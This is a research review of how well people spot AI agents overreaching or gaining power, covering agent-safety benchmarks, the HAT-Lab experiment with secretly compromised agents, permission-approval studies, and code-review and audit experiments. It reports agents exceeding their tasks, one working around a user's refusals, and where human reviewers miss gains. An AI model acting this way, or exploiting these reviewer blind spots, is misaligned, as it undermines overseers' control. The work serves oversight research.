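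In *AgentBoundary* (2026), four annotators labelled each of 100 groups of related cases. Pairs of annotators gave identical scores 91.5% of the time for the risk of the agent's tool calls, but only 49.6% of the time for its helpfulness. They agreed 98.6% of the time on whether the agent had misused a tool. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement, so if misuse was rare in the sample, the 98.6% doesn't show that the annotators could recognise it.

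*AURA-Eval* (2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.742, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Three people from a pool of six labelled each item, and they were unanimous on 165 of 243 items. Each item was a single thought or action, shown with the scenario around it. Labelling items singly works well for overreach, but a gain in power spread over four actions would not show up in the label for any one of them.

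Like *SysAdmin*, *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) uses people to look for harmful logs that the model judge missed. Three annotators read logs that the judge labelled harmless, and a majority vote decides whether the label was right. Voting removes careless mistakes, but it can also override an expert's judgment. If only one of the three knows what a configuration change allows an agent to do later, the other two will outvote her, and the "harmless" label will be recorded as correct.

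Some tests do recruit raters for their expertise. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) used two product-operations professionals from the internet industry to judge agents that operate phones. They had a separate label for actions that were incomplete, malformed or aimed at the wrong target but had no unsafe effect. A label like this would have helped Azarm and colleagues separate Gemini's mistakes from its gains.

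The annotators with the most relevant background worked on the data set in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025). All six had at least a master's degree, two papers at leading conferences, and three years of work in areas such as AI safety, cybersecurity policy and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). However, they validated and refined test cases rather than labelling power gains in logs. Each also had to reach a set level of agreement with the lead annotators before starting. This requirement screens out careless raters, but it could also exclude a careful rater who regularly noticed things the leads had missed.

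### Crowdworkers as judges of human agency

The study with the most lay raters, *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), tested chatbots instead of agents with tools. It measured whether AI assistants support human agency, defined as a person's capacity to shape their own future by taking action. It covered six behaviours, such as asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to the user and helping people to learn instead of giving them the answer. A model judge, OpenAI's o3, started each reply at ten points and deducted points for each fault it found from a list.

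To check the judge, o3, Sturgeon and colleagues asked 468 workers on Prolific to assess 900 of the replies, with about five workers to each reply. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.320 between a single worker and the average of the others, and 0.583 between o3 and the workers' average. When the researchers read cases where o3 and the workers disagreed, they tended to side with o3. They suggest that the workers may have known too little about the subject or spent too little time on each task, and they encourage future studies to use evaluators with domain expertise, such as teachers for the behaviour that concerns learning.

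Lack of knowledge is a plausible explanation, but more consistent scoring alone could produce the same gap. If each worker's score combines a shared signal with random noise that has four times the signal's variance, one worker's scores would have a correlation of about 0.32 with the average of four others. A rater who reported the shared signal without noise would have a correlation of about 0.75 with the average of five workers, despite knowing no more than they did. Alpha is stricter than correlation, so these numbers are not directly comparable with alpha values. But the example shows that a judge can agree with the crowd better than its members do without understanding more. Hiring more workers per reply would reduce the noise in their average score but wouldn't supply missing knowledge.

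The model judges also agreed more with each other (pairwise alpha of 0.718 to 0.797) than o3 did with people. This could reflect more careful judging or merely shared errors.

*HumanAgencyBench* measures support for human agency, which overlaps with power gains but isn't the same thing. An assistant that makes a user's important decisions gains some influence over that user, and a user who comes to rely on it becomes easier to influence again. But the workers rated single replies to a simulated user, so they couldn't see dependence build up over time. Sturgeon and colleagues expect longer interactions to affect agency and recommend studying them. The low agreement among the workers shows that lay raters differ a good deal on a related and rather abstract question, but it doesn't provide a sensitivity for lay raters or experts in detecting power gains.

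### Earlier labels from questionnaires and games

In 2022 Anthropic published about 24,500 multiple-choice questions intended to reveal risky inclinations in language models, including power-seeking. One question is whether the model will ever be advanced enough to check its own code without humans double-checking it, and the power-seeking answer is that it could start today. People wrote about a third of the questions, and a language model wrote the rest, which crowdworkers spot-checked.

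Researchers who re-examined the collection in 2024 found that the answer key for the power-seeking category was reversed. Some questions appeared more than ten times, and some answer options included a hint about which one showed a desire for power. Results also varied with who wrote the questions, as Claude 3 Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. Nobody needs professional training to spot a reversed key, and checking even ten questions should have revealed it, unless the mistake entered the files later. The error is better evidence of light checking than of the limits of lay knowledge. In any case, the workers were checking questions about what a model would choose to do, and had no record of its actions to judge.

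MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text-based games from 2023, comes closer to recorded behaviour because an agent's choices have consequences in the story. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the games' labels as covering four sources of power: physical energy, money, influence on other characters' well-being, and social influence. An agent's power score is the total of all four over a whole game, averaged over several games. The score includes social influence, which tests of system administration leave out, but like the theorists' formulas it doesn't subtract the power the agent needed for its goal.

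It is hard to tell how much expertise went into these labels. Mujtaba and colleagues describe the reference labels as the combined annotations of a set of experts, but in training their own classifiers they discard records on which crowdworkers lacked consensus. If the crowdworkers and the experts are the same people, then "expert" means something much weaker here than it does in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*

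Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask Jev*, tested an automated detector on 44 existing benchmarks covering ten kinds of misbehaviour. In the four drawn from MACHIAVELLI, the correct answer depended on the annotated consequence of a choice, but the detector was given only the scene and the two options. A human reader with the same text would also have to guess, whatever their training.

Guo and colleagues also compared two model judges on InstrumentalEval, a test for behaviour such as gathering resources as a step towards some other goal. Cohen's kappa between the judges was only 0.29 on 30 cases. The audit had human labels for two benchmarks on compliance with harmful requests, but none for power-seeking.

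None of these studies gave the same logs to groups of people with different training, so none can show whether security engineers, auditors or lay raters catch gains that the others miss. The *SysAdmin* logs would be a natural place to start such a comparison, but they have only 40 confirmed gains, all first found by a model judge. These would include few indirect gains, on which raters with different training should differ most.

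## Experiments and surveys with people who supervise AI agents

Several recent studies have asked people to work with AI agents or to approve the agents' proposed actions. The participants were finishing a job or answering a request, and nobody had told them to look for gains in power, so they may have noticed less than a rater would. But these studies include far more lay people than the tests in which people labeled agent logs, and one compares participants by professional background.

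### The "expert's paradox"

The comparison comes from *Are You Sure?* by Li, Dai and colleagues (2026). They built HAT-Lab, a simulated workplace in which people do ordinary tasks with the help of agents that the researchers have secretly compromised. The nine tasks included choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report, answering email and assessing a programmer's code. In some tasks the researchers had planted misleading text in a document that the agent would read, and in others they had tampered with the agent's memory or one of its tools. The agent then gave the user a distorted answer or leaked private information.

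The researchers recruited 303 people on Prolific and gave each of them three tasks. After each task, participants reported whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output, and both "yes" and "unsure" counted as noticing. Participants saw one of three warnings: a single notice at the start, a small reminder beside every reply, or an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious.

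With the single notice, participants noticed something in 8.6% of cases, with a rate of 6.8% for IT professionals and 9.6% for general users. The professionals also did worse on the two coding tasks, where they might have been expected to do best. When the agent recommended a harmful software package, none of them noticed anything, compared with 8.1% of general users. When it misjudged a programmer's code, 9.1% of the professionals and 13.5% of the general users noticed. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed something in 4.6% of cases, compared with 10.7% for people with less education.

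Li and colleagues call this the expert's paradox. They attribute it to experts using their knowledge to check what the agent produces while taking for granted how it produced it. An experienced programmer, for example, would check the quality of suggested code without asking why the agent had suggested it. In the three-step model of detection, this habit lowers n, the chance of noticing the action. Radiologists searching for one kind of abnormality can overlook an unexpected object in a scan for much the same reason.

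The explanation is plausible, but it comes from participants' comments, not a test. One person said they trusted the AI with the logic and only checked for simple syntax errors. An IT professional reported missing the risk alerts because they were concentrating on the problem. Li and colleagues describe this absorption as common to all users, so it can't explain a gap between the two groups. To test the rest of the explanation, researchers could put some faults in the product and others in the process, and see whether experts miss only those in the process.

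### Is the paradox real?

The difference between 6.8% and 9.6% is small. The counts and intervals in the table below are not in the paper. They are based on the assumption that every participant gave three answers, which reproduces all the published percentages.

| Warning | IT professionals who noticed | General users who noticed | General users' lead, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 14 of 207 (6.8%) | 33 of 342 (9.6%) | 2.9 points (−1.7 to 7.5) |
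| Reminder beside each reply | 16 of 87 (18.4%) | 20 of 93 (21.5%) | 3.1 points (−8.5 to 14.8) |
| Interrupting alert | 14 of 63 (22.2%) | 31 of 117 (26.5%) | 4.3 points (−8.7 to 17.3) |

All three intervals include zero. The general users lead in each row, which is some evidence for the paradox, but combining the rows gives a lead of 3.2 points with an interval from −1.3 to 7.7. The true intervals are probably wider, because three answers from one person are not independent. A study would need about 1,400 answers from each group, or about 470 people per group doing three tasks each, to have a good chance of confirming a lead of 2.9 points.

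The experiment gives little support to the idea that experts are worse at noticing a compromised agent. It is stronger evidence against a large advantage for IT professionals who are busy with something else, because even the most favourable end of the interval in the first row puts them less than two points ahead of other people.

The coding tasks provide even less evidence, because fewer people did them. The percentages would fit 22 professionals and 37 general users. If those counts are right, three people noticed something on the task with the harmful package, all general users. If background made no difference, all three would still be general users about 24% of the time.

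The education result is statistically stronger, with a reported p-value of 0.0028. But a master's degree may be in a field unrelated to software, such as history, and Li and colleagues don't separate the effect of a degree from that of an IT job.

The paper also gives conflicting accounts of group sizes and task assignment. It says that random assignment put 101, 103 and 99 people in the three warning conditions, but its results list 183, 60 and 60. Both sets add up to 303, but only the second fits the published rates if each person did three tasks. The main text says that participants received a random block of three tasks, whereas an appendix says that the block with the coding and medical tasks went to people with relevant backgrounds. If the appendix is right, the two groups faced different mixtures of tasks, and some of the "general users" who did the coding tasks were experienced programmers.

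Li and colleagues also use "expert" loosely. Their professionals total 119, exactly the number of participants who gave their occupation as IT or technical. By this definition, a database administrator booking a taxi would be an expert and a nurse using the medical agent would be a general user. They acknowledge that they defined experts mainly by technical background, and leave open whether the paradox holds in medicine, human resources or finance.

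Finally, HAT-Lab doesn't test how well people label power gains. An outsider had corrupted each agent, and the harm was often a bad answer rather than new access or authority for the agent. Every task also contained an attack, so the experiment has no harmless cases from which to calculate specificity. Some participants who answered "yes" had noticed something other than the attack. Under the weakest warning, participants correctly described what had gone wrong in only 2.7% of cases.

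### Sceptics and experts

Li and colleagues found that participants who reported relying on their own judgement noticed something in 19.6% of cases, across all three warnings. The rate for all participants was 14.1%, which implies about 11% for those who relied on other information. The gap between these two groups, nearly nine points, is almost three times as large as the one between IT professionals and general users.

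Participants said what they had relied on only after finishing the task. Spotting a strange recommendation could therefore have led them to trust the agent less and to report using their own judgement. So their answers don't establish that developers should recruit sceptics, whatever their profession.

Attitudes measured beforehand are better evidence, but the results are mixed. The 85 people who noticed at least one problem had started with slightly less trust in AI than the other 218 (3.68 against 3.96 on a five-point scale), and more of them had encountered faults in AI systems before (81% against 65%). But in a separate analysis, people who said at the start that they often checked an AI's work noticed 8.26% of the attacks, compared with 8.22% for people who said they checked less. Confidence made no clear difference either. This suggests that a developer who wants sceptical raters shouldn't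 select them by asking how careful they are.

The experiment also doesn't show whether sceptics are more accurate or just more suspicious. It included no harmless tasks, so someone who answered "yes" every time would have had a perfect score. A developer could find out before hiring anyone by giving candidates some logs with planted gains and some without, and checking how often they answer "yes" to each kind.

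### Which kinds of overreach lay people stop

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment that included harmless actions as well as overreach. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, each supervised an imaginary assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant took 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 were overreach.

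Participants worked under one of three systems. Some had to allow or deny every action. Others let a language model handle the actions it classified as within the request, and decided the rest themselves. A third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action (spending, sending, deleting and reading private information).

The people who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions. If blocking counts as a flag, their sensitivity was about 60% and their specificity about 94%, close to those of the invented rater in the first section. Overreach made up 39% of the actions here. If it made up only 2%, most of these people's flags would be false alarms too.

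Approval varied by action, as the table shows. People with standing rules saw an action only if their rule for it was "ask", so the right-hand column excludes anyone who had already allowed or forbidden that action.

| Overreaching action | Approved by people who decided on every action | Approved by people whose own rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 100% |
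| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |

Excluding the phone call, which was an outlier, the people who decided on every action would have blocked about 68% of the overreach. The other six actions cost money, destroyed something or exposed private information, and most people objected to them without any special training. The differences among those six are too small to interpret with only 34 people in this group. An observed rate of 35%, for example, could easily reflect a true rate anywhere between 21% and 52%.

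Lay people therefore seem to recognise overreach best when its consequence is familiar from their own lives. But those who approved the phone call may still have recognised that nobody had asked for it, and been glad to have the flight confirmed. Yan distinguishes what the task required from what the user would like.

There is stronger evidence that people sometimes knowingly approve overreach. Before the simulated day began, participants said how an assistant should handle similar situations. In 56 cases, a participant who wrote their own rules had answered "never" to such a question and was later asked to decide on the matching action. They approved it in 24 of those cases. A lay person is very unlikely to forget what "private messages" means within ten minutes, so the problem must lie in the decision rather than in recognising the action. In the three-step model, this is a failure of *a*,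 the judgement that an action is unauthorised.

The experiment provides little evidence about the first two steps. A prompt announced each action that needed a decision, so participants could hardly miss it, and a plain-language description explained what would happen. These descriptions supplied much of what a developer might otherwise hire an expert to explain, but they covered only the immediate consequence. A security engineer might worry more about access to private messages, since these can contain password-reset links that could let the agent into other accounts. Yan had no expert group, so we don't know whether engineers would have blocked that action more often.

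The system people used to make decisions also affected their answers a good deal. Participants with standing rules blocked only about 40% of the overreach, because they mostly chose "ask" and then approved what they were asked about. The language model sent participants all seven overreaching actions, along with three necessary ones, and they still approved 46% of the overreach. These differences between systems are several times larger than HAT-Lab's gap between IT professionals and general users. Any comparison of experts with lay raters would have to show both groups the actions in the same way.

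Yan first assigned people to the three systems at random but later added more only to the group with standing rules, so assignment was only partly random. The results were similar without the added participants, who don't affect the figures for people who decided on every action. A more serious limitation is that the day was scripted, so participants didn't risk their own money or messages.

### When the harm is spread over several steps

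Each of Yan's overreaching actions could be judged on its own, unlike the indirect gains that matter most here. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies harm that builds up over several steps. In its main example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice records into a file and later asks permission to send it to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks harmless to anyone who has forgotten how the agent made it.

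The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media. Each saw six unsafe requests and six legitimate ones, on one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
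| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. The final screen added no new facts but connected them, for example by showing that the attachment came from the full invoice records. It did not state that sending the file would break the user's instruction. After statistical adjustment, this screen reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

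With the full log, participants approved 29 of 80 unsafe requests whose harm depended on earlier steps (36%) and 10 of 40 whose harm was visible in the request itself (25%). This difference is consistent with lay people having trouble tracing consequences, but the numbers are too small to establish that. Stating the consequence lowered the rates to 28% and 18%, respectively. In the most complex cases, which depended on links across several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 requests whether or not the consequence was stated.

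*An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026) describes students deciding whether to authorise "skills", which are add-ons that combine code with instructions for an agent. One student wrote afterwards, "I did not connect persistence=true to the agent operating as a background daemon". A daemon is a program that keeps running unseen, so the setting would let the agent stay active after the user thought it had finished. The student had noticed the setting but hadn't traced its consequence, and tracing consequences is where a security engineer ought to have the largest advantage.

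Software that states the consequence could give anyone part of that advantage. But the statements in the volunteers' experiment were correct because the researchers had prepared them. When Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor that would have to produce such statements itself, it recognised 95% of the violations visible in a single request and 86% of those that depended on earlier steps. A rater who relied on it would be more likely to miss violations that depend on earlier steps, which lay people already struggle to recognise.

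The obvious next experiment is to have security engineers and auditors judge the same requests. If the engineers did as well with a plain log as the volunteers did with the consequence written out, that would be good evidence that their training helps them trace consequences. Counting the cases where the two groups disagreed would show whether the volunteers caught anything the engineers missed. So far, studies of this kind tend to recruit people at one level of experience. The 20 participants in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), for instance, were all used to AI chatbots but new to delegating tasks to an agent.

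### How software practitioners supervise agents

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied experts who use coding agents at work. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, they interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. The study measures what practitioners say they do, so it can't provide a detection rate, but it shows where they look and what they consider dangerous.

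Practitioners mainly understand an agent through its output and logs. In the survey, 74% said they review its changes by hand, and 67% said they read its logs or stated reasoning. They know much less about how the agent decides what to do, when it asks for permission and where their data goes. One interviewee said it was impossible to see what an agent's sub-agents (helpers that it starts for parts of a task) were doing or what instructions they had. Nearly 63% of respondents sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed.

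Even so, 73% of respondents rated their understanding of agents as full. Nearly half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, described theirs as partial or absent. The two groups answered in different formats, so the contrast may exaggerate the overconfidence. In HAT-Lab, the people most confident of spotting problems with AI noticed no more of them than anyone else, which is another reason to discount such ratings.

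Practitioners base what they permit largely on the type of action. More than three quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or obtain higher privileges. Almost all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access. About 62% would never let an agent see sensitive data, and 56% would never give it root or sudo access.

Given the last figure, many of the surveyed practitioners would presumably have flagged the routine uses of sudo that the *SysAdmin* test exempts. People in related technical jobs can evidently have different ideas of normal behaviour, so "a rater with a software background" is too vague a description for a study of power gains.

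Rules of this kind should catch a request for root access, because the request is explicit, but they protect less well against indirect gains in power. For example, an agent that only reads files can still collect what it needs for a later action.

The practitioners' attention also varies. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% that they skim them, and 21% that they approve them by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver some work, described testing the result and shipping it without reading anything. Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts. This suggests that past approvals would make poor training labels, because a model trained on them would learn what people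 clicked when they were tired or in a hurry. The 93% figure is not a rate of missed overreach, since most prompts are probably legitimate.

Many practitioners avoid the problem by limiting the agent before it starts. Half of the respondents set constraints, such as directories the agent can't touch or commands it can't run. Others rely on a sandbox, an enclosed environment where mistakes do little damage. These limits need no vigilance once they are in place, but an agent can stay within them while doing far more than its task requires.

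Two interviewees had seen agents overreach. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change a single project, and it changed other projects as well. The other found that an agent with full permission had created extra files and edited a project's introductory document without being asked. A list of forbidden actions would not have flagged either case, but both people recognised the overreach because they knew what they had asked for.

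A third interviewee had refused several requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee thought it had worked around the refusals, but couldn't tell whether the new approach stayed within the limits they were meant to set. Agents often look for another way to finish a task after a refusal, and sometimes the user wants them to. To judge this case, even an expert outside rater would need to know what the interviewee had meant to forbid, and a log that records only "denied" doesn't contain that information.

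## Experiments on security reviewers, auditors and lawyers

Researchers who study security reviewers usually have an answer key, unlike the interviewee who couldn't tell whether Codex had evaded a refusal. The researchers plant the flaws themselves or take them from a public collection that a committee has already scored. The reviewers in these experiments judge software written by people, and a security flaw isn't the same as a gain in power. But the experiments can separate what people know from what they have been told to look for, which the agent studies mostly don't do.

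### Scoring flaws that are already known

*The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2018) compared three groups: 35 master's students in computer science without security training, 19 students with three or four years of it, and 19 security professionals. The professionals typically had about six years of experience but no university specialisation in security. After an introductory seminar, everyone had 90 minutes to score the same 30 real software flaws from short written descriptions.

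The researchers used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an industry standard that breaks the severity of a security flaw into separate questions. They measured how many steps each answer was from the official answer given by the expert committee behind the standard. The table gives the average distance, so lower is better.

| Question about the flaw | Students without security training | Security students | Security professionals |
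|---|---|---|---|
| How close must the attacker be? | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Does the attack need special conditions? | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Must a user do something for it to work? | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| How much access must the attacker already have? | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| How badly would it expose information? | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| How badly could it corrupt information? | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
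| How badly could it disrupt the system? | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Security knowledge helped a good deal with the last three questions, which were about what damage would follow. The professionals' average error was about a third lower than the untrained students'. In the three-step model of detection, this is evidence that training raises t, the chance of tracing a consequence. It is not evidence about n, the chance of noticing, because participants already knew from the description that a flaw existed and roughly what it was.

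The smallest improvement was on the question about access, where the professionals' error was only 10% lower. This question is also the closest to what a rater of agent logs must judge, since both concern how much access something needs. The resemblance is loose, because an attacker needs access to exploit a flaw while an agent needs it to do a job. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that someone who can explain what a permission allows can also tell whether the task required it.

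The questions about special conditions and user action had only two possible answers, so the average error is the share of wrong answers. The untrained students got 47% and 45% wrong, barely better than chance. The professionals clearly beat the security students only on user action. Allodi and colleagues suggest that experience counts for less when people can't reuse a familiar way of solving a problem. They cite an experiment in which professional programmers outperformed students when using a familiar development method, but not when the method was new to them. Judging power gains in agent logs is new to almost everyone, so experience could count for less there too.

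Thirteen of the professionals described their backgrounds in more detail. Each extra year in security reduced the odds of an error by about 14% on user action and 20% on access, with no clear effect on the other five questions. The access estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 1% to 36%). Knowing about attack techniques roughly halved the odds of an error on how close an attacker must be and on whether the attack needs special conditions. Allodi and colleagues conclude that "security professional with x years of experience" may be too coarse a description for matching people to a task.

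Training also made people more confident. The untrained students reported being confident in 26% of their assessments, the security students in 51% and the professionals in 48%. Confident assessments were more accurate than others on exposed and corrupted information, but not on access. Access is the question closest to judging power, and there trained participants were about twice as likely to feel sure but only slightly more likely to be right. Allodi and colleagues also cite an experiment on cryptographic tools in which people with security skills wrote safer code than others, but not as safe as they believed.

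Two features of the study could have made the trained groups look better than they were. The answer key was a committee's judgement, and people with security training may agree with a security committee partly because they have learned the same conventions. The professionals had also signed up for a course on the scoring system, so they were presumably more interested in it than most of their colleagues. The student groups attended different universities, which weakens the comparison between them.

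### Finding a flaw without a description

A rater who opens an agent's log has to find what went wrong without a summary. Edmundson and colleagues (2013) set a task closer to this when they hired 30 developers to search a small web application with seven known flaws. None found all seven. According to Allodi and colleagues, education was unrelated to success, and people with more years in security tended to find fewer flaws.

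That last result doesn't show that experience makes reviewers worse, because thirty people is a small group for a correlation, and developers with long careers may put more or less effort than beginners into a small paid job. A more useful finding is that developers who reported more real flaws also reported more false ones, so some of them may have been more suspicious rather than more skilled.

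In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues tested how much the type of flaw affects whether reviewers find it. They asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. The instructions did not mention security. Each participant's code contained one of two flaws, both caused by failing to check what a user types in.

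One flaw allowed SQL injection, a standard example in programming textbooks, in which an attacker types text that the database treats as a command. The other flaw was in a function that let employees buy extra days of holiday. The code didn't reject negative numbers, so an employee who entered minus five days would receive money instead of paying it. After the review, the researchers warned participants that the code contained a security flaw and invited those who had missed it to look again.

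| Flaw | Found before the warning | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 13 | 15 (19%) |
| Negative days of holiday | 14 of 66 (21%) | 7 | 45 (68%) |

Participants were about three times as likely to find the textbook flaw, SQL injection, as the flaw involving negative days. Braz and colleagues describe it as seven times more likely to be found, but seven is the ratio of the odds. The warning also helped more with SQL injection. Almost half of those who had missed it found it on a second look, compared with 13% of those who had missed the negative days.

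Understanding why negative days are a problem takes little knowledge of security. An accountant would probably see it at once if asked, and so would many lay people. The difficulty was in thinking of the question. Participants who found the SQL injection mostly said it was a common flaw and easy to notice. Those who found the negative-days flaw, which was unfamiliar, mostly said they routinely checked what users could type in.

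Some gains in power could similarly be easier for experts to spot than others. A security engineer should recognise the furniture wholesaler's service account, but might notice the agent's takeover of approvals only if they habitually ask who can still do what without the agent.

Years of professional experience made no clear difference in this experiment. People did better if they often reviewed code or said they actively thought about security when writing it. Those who had taken security courses were more likely to find the SQL injection, but courses made no clear difference in an analysis that covered both flaws and controlled for other characteristics.

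Braz and colleagues also planted a programming error unrelated to security. Some participants who missed the negative days said afterwards that they had mistaken this error for the security flaw. A rater could similarly find a harmless irregularity in an agent's log, assume it was what the researchers had in mind, and stop looking.

### Telling reviewers what to look for

In a follow-up experiment, *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) changed the instructions instead of the flaws. They gave 150 participants website registration code with two flaws. When something went wrong, the code could write a user's private details, including password data, to an error log. It also protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

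One group received no instruction about security. The others were told that the researchers were interested in security issues, and two of these groups also had to work through a checklist. One checklist had 22 items, and the other had seven, all relevant to the code under review.

| Instructions | Found the leak into the log | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
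| Look for security issues | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with 7-item checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

The last figure appears as 61% in the paper, but the counts give 68%.

Asking people to look for security issues raised the chance of finding a given flaw from 12% to 54%. The participants who were asked had no more training than the others, so many of the others could presumably have found the flaws too. Several who missed them said they were focusing on something else, such as the structure of the code. One said they would have expected a separate security assessment.

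The only person to find the leak without a prompt worked in a bank and had learned about the danger from its repeated emails warning staff about sensitive information in logs. Years of experience as a professional developer made no significant difference to whether participants found either flaw.

The checklist results are more discouraging. Both lists included items that pointed to the two flaws, yet more than half of the people with either list missed the leak. The groups were too small to rule out a useful effect. For the outdated method, the seven-item list could have raised detection by as much as 28 points or lowered it by 13. Still, the results are a warning against giving lay raters a checklist in place of expert training. People can answer a relevant checklist question incorrectly, particularly if they don't know enough to work out the consequences of what they see. Lack of knowledge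 or experience was the most common explanation from people who had been told to look for security issues and still missed the outdated method.

Instructions have a similar effect on students who write code. Braz and colleagues cite research in which twelve of the students who were asked for a secure solution protected passwords to some degree, while none of those who weren't told about security stored them safely.

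Subtly reminding raters who they are seems a poor substitute for telling them what to look for. *Influences of developers perspectives on their engagement with security in code* reports an experiment in which researchers primed 124 freelance developers to think of themselves in terms of one of three social identities before they reviewed code. The priming made no significant difference to the reviews.

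These results change how to read the HAT-Lab experiment, in which IT professionals noticed no more compromised agents than general users did. Its participants were busy with a task, much like the reviewers who were told nothing about security. If both groups had received a specific instruction, the professionals' knowledge might have helped them more. To compare experts and lay raters fairly, researchers should therefore tell both groups exactly what counts as a power gain. Otherwise, the comparison may mostly measure who happened to think of looking for one.

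The code in *Less is More* always contained the flaws, so the experiment can't show how the instruction would affect people reviewing sound code. If it led them to report more false problems, some of its benefit would disappear, especially where real power gains are rare.

### Auditors and the suspicion of fraud

Auditing is closer to judging power gains in that a fraud may consist of transactions that each look legitimate, and the auditor has to decide what they mean together. But the experiments below mostly measure how suspicious auditors are or how they assess risk, and a suspicious auditor doesn't necessarily find more fraud.

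*Fraud risk assessments and auditors' professional skepticism* describes an experiment on whether an earlier assessment of fraud risk affects how sceptical professional auditors are in their later work. Auditors led to expect a low risk were the least sceptical, followed by a control group that knew nothing about the risk, and then by auditors led to expect a moderate or high risk. Staff auditors, who are junior, were more sceptical than seniors. Seniors given a high risk assessment were no more sceptical than seniors given none.

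Experience may make auditors complacent, much as an engineer might stop questioning service accounts. Alternatively, senior auditors may have learned that most odd-looking entries have innocent explanations. An experiment would need both fraudulent and honest financial accounts to distinguish these possibilities.

A developer might tell raters that the model has passed its safety tests and rarely oversteps its task. This may be true, and at a 2% base rate it would be a fair description. But if raters react as the auditors did to a low risk assessment, they will question the logs less closely. The developer could withhold the expected rate or plant enough known gains to make vigilance worthwhile, though planting gains would also inflate the number of flags if raters came to expect a gain in every few logs.

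*Quality Control Elements and Auditor Fraud Risk Assessment*, by Raslan, Hegazy and Eldawla, is more positive about experience. In their experiment with auditors at Egyptian firms with international affiliations, experience appeared to matter in assessing fraud risk, while direction and supervision within the firm did not. This is compatible with the finding about sceptical juniors, since an experienced auditor may be less suspicious overall but better at deciding which client deserves suspicion. The result also suggests that close supervision may not make up for inexperience, at least in assessing risk.

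A specific prompt can help auditors too. The dissertation *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations* tested ways of helping them work out how a client's managers were most likely to be committing fraud. Auditors identified more relevant risks when a prompt made them explicitly link warning signs and unusual results in the accounts to the managers' goals. Unlike a general request to be careful, this prompt makes auditors connect facts they might otherwise consider separately.

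The prompt would need changing for agent logs. Asking what the managers want is a sensible way to connect evidence of fraud, because fraud is deliberate. But an agent can gain power without intending to, so it would be safer to ask what the agent can do at the end of the log that it couldn't do at the start, and what people can no longer do without the agent.

### Lawyers and contracts

The experiments on code and accounts don't settle how well lawyers would judge AI power acquisition. Legal training should help a rater work out what a clause allows someone to do, but it could also change what the rater means by authority.

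In everyday speech, an agent acts without authority if nobody gave it permission. Contract law in England and the United States also recognises apparent authority, under which a company may be bound by a deal it never authorised if it gave the other side good reason to believe its representative could make it. If the wholesaler's purchasing agent agrees to a new renewal clause, a lay rater may ask whether anyone told it to, while a lawyer may ask whether the supplier could enforce the clause. If the supplier could, the lawyer might regard the contract as valid and move on, even though the agent's gain is larger because the company is bound.

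Lawyers in many fields are used to asking what a person meant to do, so some might also hesitate to label an action as power acquisition without evidence of intent, even though the definition doesn't require it. These are predictions, and a short pilot could test them before anyone pays for a large set of labels.

Power can also shift through several clauses at once. Imagine a supply contract, drafted by an agent, with three terms on different pages:

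- The supplier sends all notices to the purchasing system.
- The supplier may propose new prices at any time.
- A proposal takes effect if the company does not object within ten days.

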